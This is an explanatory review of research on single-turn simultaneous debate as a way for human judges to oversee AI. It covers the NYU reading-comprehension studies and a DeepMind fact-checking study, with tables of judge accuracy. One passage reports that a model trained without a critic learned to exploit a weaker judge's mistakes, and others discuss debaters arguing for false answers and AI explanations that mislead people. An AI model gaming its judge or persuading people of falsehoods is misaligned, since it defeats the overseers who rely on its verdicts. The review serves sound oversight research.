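# Single-turn simultaneous debate: do opposing AI arguments help human judges?

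## What is single-turn simultaneous debate, and why was it expected to help a human judge?

In single-turn simultaneous debate, two debaters, each a person or an AI model, argue for different answers to a question. Each writes one argument without seeing the other's. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, then reads both arguments and picks an answer. The format is a shortened version of debate, a longer exchange that *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

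In single-turn simultaneous debate, the experimenter assigns the two answers, so one debater always has to defend a false one. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, debaters state their own answers and may both state the same one. Each side gets only one turn and writes it without seeing the other's text, whereas Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) gave their debaters three turns by default in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*.

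Writing without seeing the opponent's argument matters more in a debate with one turn than in one with several. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) also had debaters write simultaneously, because a judge may favour whoever speaks second. But their debates ran for three turns, and from the second turn on each debater could read what the other had written so far. With a single turn, neither debater can respond to the other. For the judge, this is the same as hearing two advisers independently argue for opposite answers, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes.

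### One question and two arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tried the format on questions about long stories and printed one example in full. The story follows Seymour Pond, or Si, a retiring space pilot. The question is "What clearly showed a sense humbleness [sic] presented by Si?" The correct option is that Si did not realise the people in the Kudos Room, an exclusive bar, would see him as a celebrity. The other option is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch.

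The writer who argued for the Kudos Room said that Si had dreamed about the place while alone in his spacecraft, that he seemed taken aback when a woman there, Natalie, recognised him, and that he was as star-struck by her beauty as she was by his fame. The writer included three short quotations from the story. In one, Si sips his drink and reflects that he had dreamed of this sort of thing in space. In another, Natalie notices his space pin and Si is "disconcerted". In the last, she marvels that she is meeting Seymour Pond, and he, "gratified", offers her his nickname, Si.

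The opposing writer argued that Si's profession prized a high standard of living and marks of prestige, while Si cared for neither and wanted only enough money for necessities. This writer also gave three supporting quotations, in which Si had too little to retire on by other people's standards, preferred a small pension to two or three more trips, and would have liked something "a bit more tangible" than a watch.

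A judge who has not read the story could easily find both arguments plausible, but both have weaknesses. None of the quotations for the banquet shows Si doing anything there, and a man who wants something more tangible than a watch may just want more money. In the argument for the Kudos Room, admiring a woman's looks has little to do with humility, and Natalie's excitement, which gratifies Si, might embarrass a humble man. Neither debater had read the other's text, so neither could point out these weaknesses, and the judge has to find them alone.

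### The problem of checking answers

People increasingly need to check AI answers that they cannot easily verify, and two opposing arguments are meant to help them do so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that the text does what the client wanted. But if a second AI does the hard part of finding a few flawed lines and explains what is wrong with them, a person can judge those lines quickly.

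A simpler remedy would be to have the AI explain its own answer, but the explanation would support that answer whether or not it was right. In the experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned a bonus for each AI answer they judged correctly, yet they accepted more answers as correct after seeing the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. In the user study in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), AI explanations made people faster at checking answers against a document but worse at noticing the wrong ones.

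An opposing argument seems like a natural correction because the judge at least learns that there is a case against the answer. Parrish and colleagues drew inspiration from courtrooms and political debates, where people weigh opposing sides because nobody can look up the truth. They acknowledged the worry that the format deliberately shows people a misleading argument, but argued that AI systems already mislead people, and that this may do more harm when nothing warns the reader that an explanation could be wrong.

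### The 2018 argument, and the part that needs a reply

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two AI agents receive a question, state their answers and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things, and that agent wins while the other loses. The case for the game rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, an agent that lies will tend to lose to an honest opponent, and an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues wrote that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter.

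In their example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge would side with Bob. Then Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and the judge switches back. The debate continues until one agent can't say anything more that would change the judge's mind. The judge never has to consider everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, because the agents steer towards the one point that decides the question. Given enough turns, an idealised version of this game can settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone.

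Some of this survives when each debater writes only once, without seeing the other's argument. The judge still sees two candidate answers side by side, with the best evidence each debater could find. A debater who knows the rival answer can also attack it in advance. For example, if Alice knows that Bob will defend Bali, she could raise the passport problem in her opening argument. But Bob can't see that argument, so unless he guesses what it says, he won't mention the expedited service, and the judge chooses Alaska for a bad reason.

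The format lets a debater argue against the other answer but not refute the other argument. That is a large loss, since the 2018 claim is about refutation. It also removes a deterrent against false claims. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain that debate is attractive because debaters cannot get away with claims that their opponent can convincingly refute in front of the judge. Without a second turn, a false claim is exposed only if the judge notices it or the opponent happens to anticipate it. Parrish and colleagues found that the arguments did not make judges more accurate, and afterwards suspected that this was partly because the arguments were written independently.

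Simultaneous writing is consistent with the original idea of debate. Irving and colleagues suggested it as a way to remove any advantage from going first or second, though they warned that it might make the game noisier or harder to learn. In their version, both agents would still have read all the earlier statements. Agents lose the chance to reply to each other only when they write simultaneously and have just one turn.

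The experimental evidence in 2018 also came from a task quite unlike a person reading prose, with an image classifier as the judge. Two programs looked at a handwritten digit that the judge could not see. One committed to the true label and the other to a false one, and they then took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of six. With six pixels chosen at random, the classifier identified 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose the pixels, the honest program won on 88.9% of the images. That is a big gain, but a revealed pixel cannot be false in the way a sentence can, and each program could respond to the other's last move. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that much depended on human judges. They worried, among other things, that people might side with whatever they already believed.

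### Help with a decision, or a reward for training

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a training method. The judge's verdict serves as the reward, and over many games the agents should learn to give answers that withstand an opponent's objections. After training, a user can use an agent's answer without running a debate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to both write and criticise solutions to mathematics problems, while a weaker model judged whether each solution was correct. When they trained without the critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its solutions got worse. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. The critic read the solution before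 writing, so the exchange was not simultaneous.

Debate can also be used to assist somebody who has to make a decision now. It succeeds in this role if the judge gets the question at hand right more often. The human experiments on single-turn simultaneous debate tested this use. In one, Parrish and colleagues had human writers stand in for AI debaters. In another, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checking a sentence for accuracy saw one AI write-up arguing that it was accurate and one arguing that it was not. Neither study used the verdicts to train an AI system.

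Even if debate fails to help judges, it may therefore still be useful in training, where the contest changes how the debaters behave. But the failure matters for training too, because a judge who cannot tell the better argument from the worse one will give poor rewards. Kenton and colleagues gave this reason in 2024 for measuring judges' accuracy before anyone trained debaters on the verdicts.

### What to compare a debate with

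Judges' accuracy after a debate means little without a comparison. The most basic comparison is the unaided baseline, the accuracy of judges who do the same task without the arguments. Researchers can measure it in a separate group or in the same judges before the debate. Carro and colleagues used the same human judges, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Without the baseline, 57.6% would look only slightly better than guessing between two answers. The baseline was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to hold a false belief about the topic.

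Evidence-only assistance gives the judge quotations or search results without an argument or verdict. In the example about Si, the judge would see the six passages from the story but neither argument. Debaters usually quote evidence, and those quotations may account for all the help a debate gives the judge. If judges do as well with the evidence alone, adding the arguments has not helped them.

Average accuracy can also hide two opposite errors. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, so that the judge does worse than without it, and under-reliance means failing to follow the AI when it is right. Suppose an AI is right on half the questions, and its help raises people's accuracy by ten points on those and lowers it by ten points on the rest. The average stays the same even though the help has changed many decisions. Jain and colleagues looked for both errors by splitting their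 items according to whether the AI's own verdict was correct. They counted a drop below the unaided baseline as over-reliance when the AI was wrong, and the mistakes people still made as under-reliance when it was right. This split is more necessary for debate than for other formats, because an AI that argues both sides gives the judge no single answer to follow.

Debate researchers have most often compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the experimenter assigns the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's ratings of their outputs. If the raters cannot tell true from false, a model may learn only to sound right, and a consultant defending a wrong answer represents that model.

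Consultancy is a flawed baseline for measuring how much debate helps, because it can leave people less accurate than if they had no help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among those who started with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate. About half of debate's final 15.2-point lead came from consultancy making people less accurate. For this reason, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let their consultant defend its own answer instead of assigning it one. The problem may also grow as consultants get stronger. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reviews experiments in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result, so debate's lead over consultancy could widen even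 if judges did no better with debate.

Judges can therefore do better with debate than with consultancy, yet no better than they would with no help. The 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, which used AI models as judges, came close to a clear example of this. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy across all nine tasks. But on text questions where the debaters had no material that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat answering alone. GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate than without one, while for Gemini Pro 1.0 the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters, did worse after reading a debate than when answering alone, and so did Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. Those debates ran for three rounds, and cutting them to one made no significant difference to the judges' accuracy.

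## Did opposing arguments help people answer questions about a story they had not read?

Two experiments at New York University in 2022 tested this with human judges. In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) wrote that his group wanted a way for people to answer hard questions about a text of some 5,000 words without anyone spending the twenty minutes it takes to read it. Reading time stood in for expertise. Someone who had read the whole story played the expert, and someone with a minute or two to look at it played the layperson who needed help. Because careful readers can establish the right answers, the researchers could check whether the help had worked, which they could not do with a question that nobody can answer yet.

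### The stories and the questions

The questions came from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset that a team with some of the same members had built at the same university. The team collected 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 texts, most of them science fiction stories from the free online library Project Gutenberg. They paid 22 writers, mostly people with a background in literature or teaching, to read texts in full and write ten questions about each, with four possible answers per question. Writers earned extra for hard questions.

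Pang and colleagues tested how hard each question was by giving five people 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another five seconds to pick an answer. They counted a question as hard if most of the five got it wrong, which happened for about half of the questions. Other people read the texts with no time limit, and the researchers dropped any question that these readers found ambiguous or could not agree on. A new group then answered a sample of the questions, also with no time limit. Their majority answer was correct on 93.5% of all the sampled questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. The answers are therefore in the stories, but hurried readers often miss them, which leaves room for debate to improve their accuracy.

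### Fourteen writers and 194 judges

For the single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues cut each question down to the correct answer and one wrong answer. A wrong answer qualified if at least three of the five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of those who had read the whole story called it the most tempting wrong option. Many wrong answers met both conditions.

The researchers then hired 14 experienced writers through Upwork, a freelancing site, after a paid trial. Each writer read a story and argued for one assigned answer to each question in at most 500 characters (roughly 80 words), attaching one to three quotations from the story, called snippets, of up to 250 characters each. The researchers didn't tell the writers which answers were correct, but the writers must often have known from reading the story. When a judge picked their answer, writers earned a bonus of ten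 cents if it was correct and fifty cents if it was wrong, because a wrong answer is harder to defend. The released data contain 2,944 arguments about 112 stories, in 1,472 pairs of one argument for the correct answer and one for a wrong answer.

The 194 judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online jobs, and had all scored at least 90% on a short reading test. A judge could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock. The story then appeared on screen, together with whatever help the condition allowed:

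- In the passage condition, judges had only the story. This was the unaided baseline.
- In the passage-and-snippets condition, they also had the quotations that both writers had picked. Clicking on one scrolled the story to that spot and highlighted it. This was evidence-only assistance.
- In the full condition, they had the story, the snippets and the two arguments.

When time ran out, everything disappeared and the judge had 30 seconds to choose an answer. Judges earned a base rate of 15 cents plus 40 cents for each correct answer, to discourage guessing. Three judges answered each question in each condition. Judges rotated through all three conditions and never saw the same question twice, so differences between the conditions are unlikely to come from easier questions or better judges. About one task in ten was an easy attention check, and the typical judge got 88.9% of these right.

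### The quotations helped and the arguments did not

Judges were most accurate with the story and the snippets, and least accurate with the story alone. The full condition fell in between. The order was the same whether Parrish and colleagues counted the questions that all three judges got right or those that at least two did. They gave exact percentages only after sorting the questions by how the wrong answer had qualified:

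| Wrong answer qualified because it tempted | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| both hurried and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| full readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

About half of the questions belong in the top row. The snippets raised overall accuracy by roughly five to seven points, and adding the arguments then lowered it by two or three, regardless of how the remaining questions divide between the other two rows.

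Judges who saw both the arguments and the quotations, as a user of single-turn debate normally would, scored a few points above the unaided baseline. Parrish and colleagues could have reported this as a small success for debate if they had left out the middle condition, in which judges saw only the quotations. Including that condition showed that the gain came from the quotations.

The snippets helped, which is a little surprising because advocates chose them and half of those advocates were arguing for a wrong answer. But the snippets were real quotations from the story even when advocates chose them selectively, much like the pixels in the 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues. Hurried readers could also use the snippets to find where to look. Two writers arguing for opposite answers will together mark many of the passages that matter, and a judge who clicks through to those passages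 can read the lines around them.

The arguments swayed judges, but not towards the correct answer. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges became about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose that answer than they were with the story alone. Each extra snippet added 4.2 points when judges also saw the arguments and 2.8 points when they did not. Arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones, so favouring longer arguments did not help judges choose correctly. The researchers also looked for words that were typical of correct or persuasive arguments and found no clear pattern. Judges improved slightly with practice, by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, but this happened in all three conditions, so they do not seem to have learned a skill specific to reading the arguments.

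One result in the table is hard to explain. On the questions in the middle row, at least three out of five hurried readers had chosen the wrong answer, yet judges with only the story got 70.2% right, their best score in that condition. These judges had twice as long as the hurried readers and only two answers to choose from, but that was true of every row, and Parrish and colleagues said they had no compelling explanation. Chance may be part of the reason, since three out of five people could miss a question that isn't especially hard. Even without arguments, judges who could search the story for 90 seconds scored well above the 50% expected from guessing.

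Judges with snippets still had plenty of room to improve. Choosing between two answers, they got fewer than three in four questions right, while unhurried readers had got about nine in ten of QuALITY's hard questions right with four options.

### A second turn, and the option to abstain

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed partly because neither writer could respond to the other. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), reused the stories, questions and first-round arguments, and added a round of replies. The researchers paid new writers, who each saw both original arguments and wrote a counter-argument to one of them, with further quotations if they wanted.

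In the published example, a machine controls an alien ship that has trapped a group of passengers, and the question asked is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering the passengers unharmed to the machine's masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the correct answer had already pointed out in the first round that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opposing writer had inferred them from the masters' wish to receive the passengers undamaged.

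In the second round, the debater defending the correct answer repeated that the story has no bounty hunters and added a quotation in which the machine explains that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The opposing debater called the correct argument deceptive for leaving out the masters' ill intent, and again suggested that they were probably bounty hunters. The quotation about the masters' plans was the only useful information the second round gave a judge who had read the first.

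The researchers screened judges more strictly this time. From 144 applicants on Upwork, they picked 32 for a pilot, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who were most accurate when they could see the story. The judges had up to five minutes for each judgment. Judging by their pilot times, this was long enough for most of them to read the arguments and then look through the story. They judged each question twice, first with the opening material and then with the counter-arguments added. In the comparison condition, they saw the story and the snippets but no arguments. The researchers left out the story-only condition because the first study had already shown that snippets help.

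Judges answered on a seven-point slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and each end meant full confidence in one of the answers. Under the simple scheme, a fully confident correct answer earned 60 cents, a fully confident wrong one cost 60 cents, and abstaining earned 15 cents. Abstaining was therefore the better choice unless the judge was at least about 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers had expected, so a second scheme rewarded caution more. A fully confident correct answer earned 45 cents, a wrong one cost 55 cents, and abstaining earned 20 cents, which made abstaining the better choice below about 75%. The last column of the table leaves out abstentions.

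| Scheme | Judgment | Help with the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | First | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Simple | First | Snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Simple | Second | Snippets | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Simple | Second | Snippets and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Cautious | First | Snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
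| Cautious | First | Snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Cautious | Second | Snippets | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Cautious | Second | Snippets and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Under the simple scheme, judges who read the arguments were right slightly less often and wrong slightly more often, and the counter-arguments did not change that. Under the cautious scheme, judges who read them were again right slightly less often, but they abstained more often instead of making more mistakes.

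None of these differences between conditions was large enough to rule out chance. The researchers ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether each feature of an experiment affects the results, alone or in combination with the others. With abstentions removed, they found no reliable effect on accuracy from whether judges saw arguments, whether it was their first or second judgment, the payment scheme, or any combination of the three.

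The confidence ratings were consistent with these results. Under the simple payment scheme, judges who saw arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right, which is worrying for a method meant to protect people from persuasive falsehoods. Under the cautious scheme, they were slightly less likely to be confident, whether right or wrong. When the researchers ran the same test on the full seven-point scale, only the payment scheme had a reliable effect. They concluded that arguments might do some harm when little is at stake and make no difference when a wrong answer is costly, but the harm was not statistically significant.

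Poor writing does not seem to explain the result. Four of the researchers read four of the stories and rated every argument about them from 1 to 10, with two raters for each question. A high score meant that the rater could not think of a much better case for that answer. First-round arguments averaged 7.5 for correct answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. The raters also judged that 90% of the counter-arguments for correct answers, and 85% of those for wrong ones, clearly responded to the argument they were attacking.

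The honest side had only a small advantage in the ratings, scoring 7.5 to the other side's 7.2, and the reply widened the gap by only half a point. But these ratings measure effort more than persuasiveness, because raters scored each argument against the best one available for that answer. A writer could therefore score well by making the best possible case for a hopeless answer.

### How small an effect could the studies have detected?

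The first study was fairly large, which makes its finding of no benefit more informative. With 1,472 questions and three judges for each, every condition had at least 4,400 judgments. At around 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is about one percentage point if the judgments are independent. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or just under three points. Judgments by the same person are not fully independent, so three or four points is a safer estimate of the smallest difference the study could reliably detect.

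Accuracy was two or three percentage points lower with the arguments than with the snippets alone, which makes even a small real benefit unlikely in this setting. The study would very probably have detected a five-point gain. The drop is close to the limit of what the study could distinguish from chance, so Parrish and colleagues seem right to report only that the arguments had no clear effect.

The second study provides much weaker evidence. The researchers did not report how many judgments each percentage was based on, but the table allows a rough estimate. Among judges who saw no arguments under the simple payment scheme, wrong answers rose from 17.1% to 17.5% between the first and second judgments, while abstentions fell from 8.0% to 7.7%. If this was one judge switching from abstaining to a wrong answer, one answer made up about a third of a percentage point, and each row is based on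 roughly 300 judgments. With so few judgments, the study would probably have detected only a difference of about ten percentage points or more, or about seven if the two payment schemes are combined. The reported statistics also imply that only 13 judges were included in the analysis, so one or two unusual judges could have shifted the averages.

Counter-arguments could therefore have helped or hurt by five points without the study detecting it. The results rule out little beyond a very large improvement from one round of replies.

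### What the design leaves open

People wrote the arguments because models could not yet write them well. When Pang and colleagues released QuALITY, the best model they tested answered 55.4% of the dataset's questions correctly. Bowman called the experiment an oracle setting, meaning that skilled, well-paid people stood in for an AI better than any that existed. If good human arguments don't help judges, there seems little point in training a model to write similar ones.

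That reasoning holds only if the human arguments were close to what an ideal debater would write, and the working conditions make this doubtful. Parrish and colleagues estimated that a writer needed about an hour per story to produce about 14 arguments. If reading the story took twenty minutes, the writer had about three minutes for each argument, including finding quotations. A stronger debater might more often find the one passage that settles the question.

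Models are now much better at these questions. On the *QuALITY* leaderboard, which NYU's language-model group last updated in September 2024, the top system scores 83.1%, and *PEEK* (2026) describes the benchmark as relatively easy, with even small models scoring above 70%. Someone repeating the study today could use AI debaters that answer questions about the stories well, although a person with a real question about a story could also just ask the model.

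The judges' access to the story matters more, I think, than who wrote the arguments.

A judge who can search the text for 90 seconds, or for five minutes, can often find the answer without help. Michael and colleagues, from the same university, later suggested that judges may have paid little attention to the arguments because they learned more from skimming the story. Elasky and colleagues conclude from the research on QuALITY that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, so some of its benefit elsewhere probably comes from finding evidence, not from better checking of claims. Neither New York University study shows how well the arguments would work for a judge who cannot look at the source, or who could look but would not understand it.

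The comparison with snippets is also a demanding test of the arguments. Writers picked the quotations to support their arguments, so judges who saw only the quotations were already getting part of what a debate produces. No group saw arguments alone, and none saw quotations picked by a neutral reader. It is therefore unclear whether an ordinary search tool would have helped as much as the snippets did, or whether two people with opposing goals find better evidence than one neutral reader.

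Some of the questions may not suit debate either. While rating the arguments, Parrish and colleagues noticed that some questions have one clearly right answer and one false one, so the honest writer can point to facts while the other has to take lines out of context or lie. Other questions ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers can be partly right. The researchers suspected that these interpretive questions made the task especially difficult for debate.

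Beth Barnes, who had run earlier debate experiments on long texts, described a similar problem in a comment on Bowman's post. When the question was whether a passage implied something, her human debaters often did not know why they read it as they did, so they could not explain their reasons to a judge. Evidence scattered across many weak quotations also caused trouble. But she guessed that the single-turn study had a simpler problem, which was that one turn was not deep enough.

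Faulty questions probably don't explain much of the shortfall. In a later experiment, Michael and colleagues asked debaters who had read the stories whether the official answers were right, and estimated from the replies that a perfect judge would score about 92.5%. Michael and colleagues had filtered their questions more strictly, so the ceiling in the 2022 studies may have been somewhat lower, but it is very unlikely to have been in the low seventies.

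### How the researchers read their results

Bowman took the single-turn result as only "a very slight update" towards thinking that debate is hard to use in practice, and told readers that it probably shouldn't change their minds unless they cared about this exact, constrained version. The paper also said the study was not strong evidence against the usefulness of debate in general. When a reader asked where one-turn debate might work, Bowman saw no particular reason for optimism, but suggested it might work for fairly simple questions, where a writer can give the complete argument and any flaw is easy to see. Otherwise, Bowman thought, it would need an extremely careful judge, and people working under time pressure are not careful enough.

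Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, welcomed the negative result as a foundation for testing more sophisticated formats. He strongly suspected that debates with several turns could handle these questions, though they might have to become quite complicated. He wrote that if they could not, it would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning.

The two-turn study was a quick first check of that hope, and its conclusion was firmer than the first study's: debate was not a helpful format for multiple-choice reading comprehension and might even do harm. The researchers left open that it could work elsewhere, such as on highly technical tasks. In October 2022, Bowman reported the new result in a comment on the original post. The group was still broadly optimistic about debate, "but not on this task", and not with such tight limits on time and discussion.

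## Did opposing arguments help people check the facts in AI-written answers?

Google DeepMind tested single-turn debate on a more practical task than answering questions about science fiction. In experiments that Jain and colleagues first posted in October 2025 and revised in 2026, people judged whether single sentences from a chatbot's answers were factually accurate. This time an AI wrote the arguments, and the judges could search the web. One of the nine kinds of help the researchers tested, "AI Debate", showed judges a write-up for each verdict. The researchers described it as analogous to one-turn, simultaneous debate.

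### The sentences and the people who checked them

The researchers sampled 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot (then called Bard), gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. In their illustrative example, a user asks why some lakes are green. The chatbot's answer is that the color comes from algae that feed on phosphorus and nitrogen, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Three trained fact-checkers rated every sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the correct answer. They excluded any sentence that at least one fact-checker thought contained nothing to check.

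Jain and colleagues recruited the judges through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. After a short tutorial and a quiz, each judge spent the rest of a paid hour on the task, with the chatbot's full answer on screen for context. In the main experiment, judges averaged about four minutes per sentence, far longer than the 90 seconds that judges had in the first New York University study.

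Judges could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, or say that they couldn't confidently assess it. The researchers counted "unsupported" and "disputed" as "inaccurate", so both were mistakes when the sentence was true. They always counted "can't confidently assess" as a mistake. This scoring may have lowered debate's score by a few points, because a judge who has just read a case for each side has more reason than other judges to choose "disputed" or "can't confidently assess".

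### How the AI argued for both verdicts

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check a sentence in five steps. It splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each one, selects the most relevant quotations, explains whether they support each claim, and gives a verdict. The sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is judged accurate. A program checks that the quotations match the search results word for word.

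One sample write-up checks a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C. The AI splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that they provide a significant part of a person's daily need. It then explains that adults need 40 mg a day and that 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8 mg, a figure from the US Department of Agriculture. But the explanation leaves out the usual range for fresh strawberries, 5 to 50 mg per 100 grams, which appears in another of the AI's own quotations. The verdict of "accurate" is probably still right, but a judge would have to read the quotations to learn how much the figures vary.

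The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence. On average, about 33 of the runs passed an automatic format check. The majority verdict among those runs became the AI's verdict, and the share of them that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 out of 33 runs concluded that a sentence was accurate, the AI's verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

Most groups of judges saw material from a single run. The researchers had trained another model to score write-ups as human raters would, and they chose the highest-scoring run among those that reached the majority verdict. For the debate, they chose the highest-scoring run on each side, and judges saw both write-ups in full, including the search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts, but not the AI's confidence.

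In both runs, the AI was checking whether the sentence was true rather than arguing for an assigned answer, and the two runs happened to disagree. The write-ups were independent, as simultaneous debate requires, but the AI did not write either one to answer an opponent. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they had not trained it to argue for both sides.

This way of making a debate works only when the AI's runs reach different verdicts, because otherwise there is no opposing write-up to show. For the sentences in the main analysis, the AI's confidence was at most 62%, so at least 38% of its runs had reached the other verdict. That was about a dozen runs for a typical sentence, and the opposing write-up was the best of them.

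### The 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, while unaided individuals were right 75.1% of the time. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. When the researchers used a majority vote of unaided people for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

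Jain and colleagues therefore compared the different kinds of help on these 280 sentences. A sensible system would pass these sentences to a person, so this is where that person's accuracy matters. They are also a much harder test. A display that simply persuaded people to agree with the AI would raise their accuracy on the full set from 75.1% towards 87.7%, which would look like a success. On the 280 sentences, where the AI is wrong two times in five, the same display would lower their accuracy towards 60.5%.

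On the 280 chosen sentences, the judges were also better at checking facts than the AI. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk from before the results were ready, had described the project as a kind of sandwich, in which the AI was better at checking facts than the judges but worse than experts, which is the situation debate was meant for. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off because it gave nearly the best results on the same data, which probably exaggerated the judges' lead a little. It did not create the lead, though, since a new group of unaided judges later scored 67.3% on these sentences.

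### Debate scored lowest of ten groups

For the main experiment, the researchers divided a pool of Prolific workers into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and started all ten at the same time. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's write-up, and one saw the debate. Each person rated about 36 sentences from a set of 611 that included the 280, so each sentence got roughly four ratings per group. Every group that received help also received warnings that the help could be misleading.

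Judges who saw the debate were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% for judges who had no help. Debate was the only kind of help that left judges less accurate than those with no help, but the gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear 37% of the time if debate made no difference).

The highest-scoring group of judges saw the AI's search results and the quotations it chose, but not its reasoning or verdict. They scored 73.3%, significantly better than judges without help (p = 0.023) and judges who saw the debate (p = 0.003). None of the other seven kinds of help made a significant difference, including the search results alone, the verdict alone, and the full write-up with or without the AI's confidence.

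The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the effect of debate that runs from about nine points worse than no help to about three points better. This version of debate is therefore very unlikely to have a large benefit, although a small one remains possible.

The benefit of the quotations is less certain than it looks. Nine kinds of help were each compared with one baseline, so there was a fair chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The quotations' p-value of 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for this. The 8.4-point gap between the quotations and the debate is better supported, because it would still be significant after the same correction for nine comparisons.

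### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

To look for over-reliance and under-reliance, Jain and colleagues scored the sentences that the AI had got right separately from those it had got wrong. The two results combine into the overall accuracy like this:

accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong)

Here p is the share of sentences the AI got right, 0.605. Judges who saw the search results and quotations scored 79.3% when the AI was right and 64.0% when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was 0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3%. Judges with no help scored 71.3% and 61.5%, or 67.4% overall. The paper gives this unaided baseline as 69.3% in one caption but repeatedly as 67.3% in the text, and the calculation shows that the lower figure must be correct.

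| What judges saw | Overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 71% | about 65% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Full write-up without confidence | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

The figures marked "about" are estimates. For debate, the paper's text gives the split only as regression coefficients. On sentences that the AI got right, the coefficient was −0.115, so debate multiplied a judge's odds of being correct by about 0.89. Those odds were 71.3 to 28.7 without help, so accuracy with debate was about 69%. The formula then gives about 59% for the remaining sentences. The other estimates come from the same formula.

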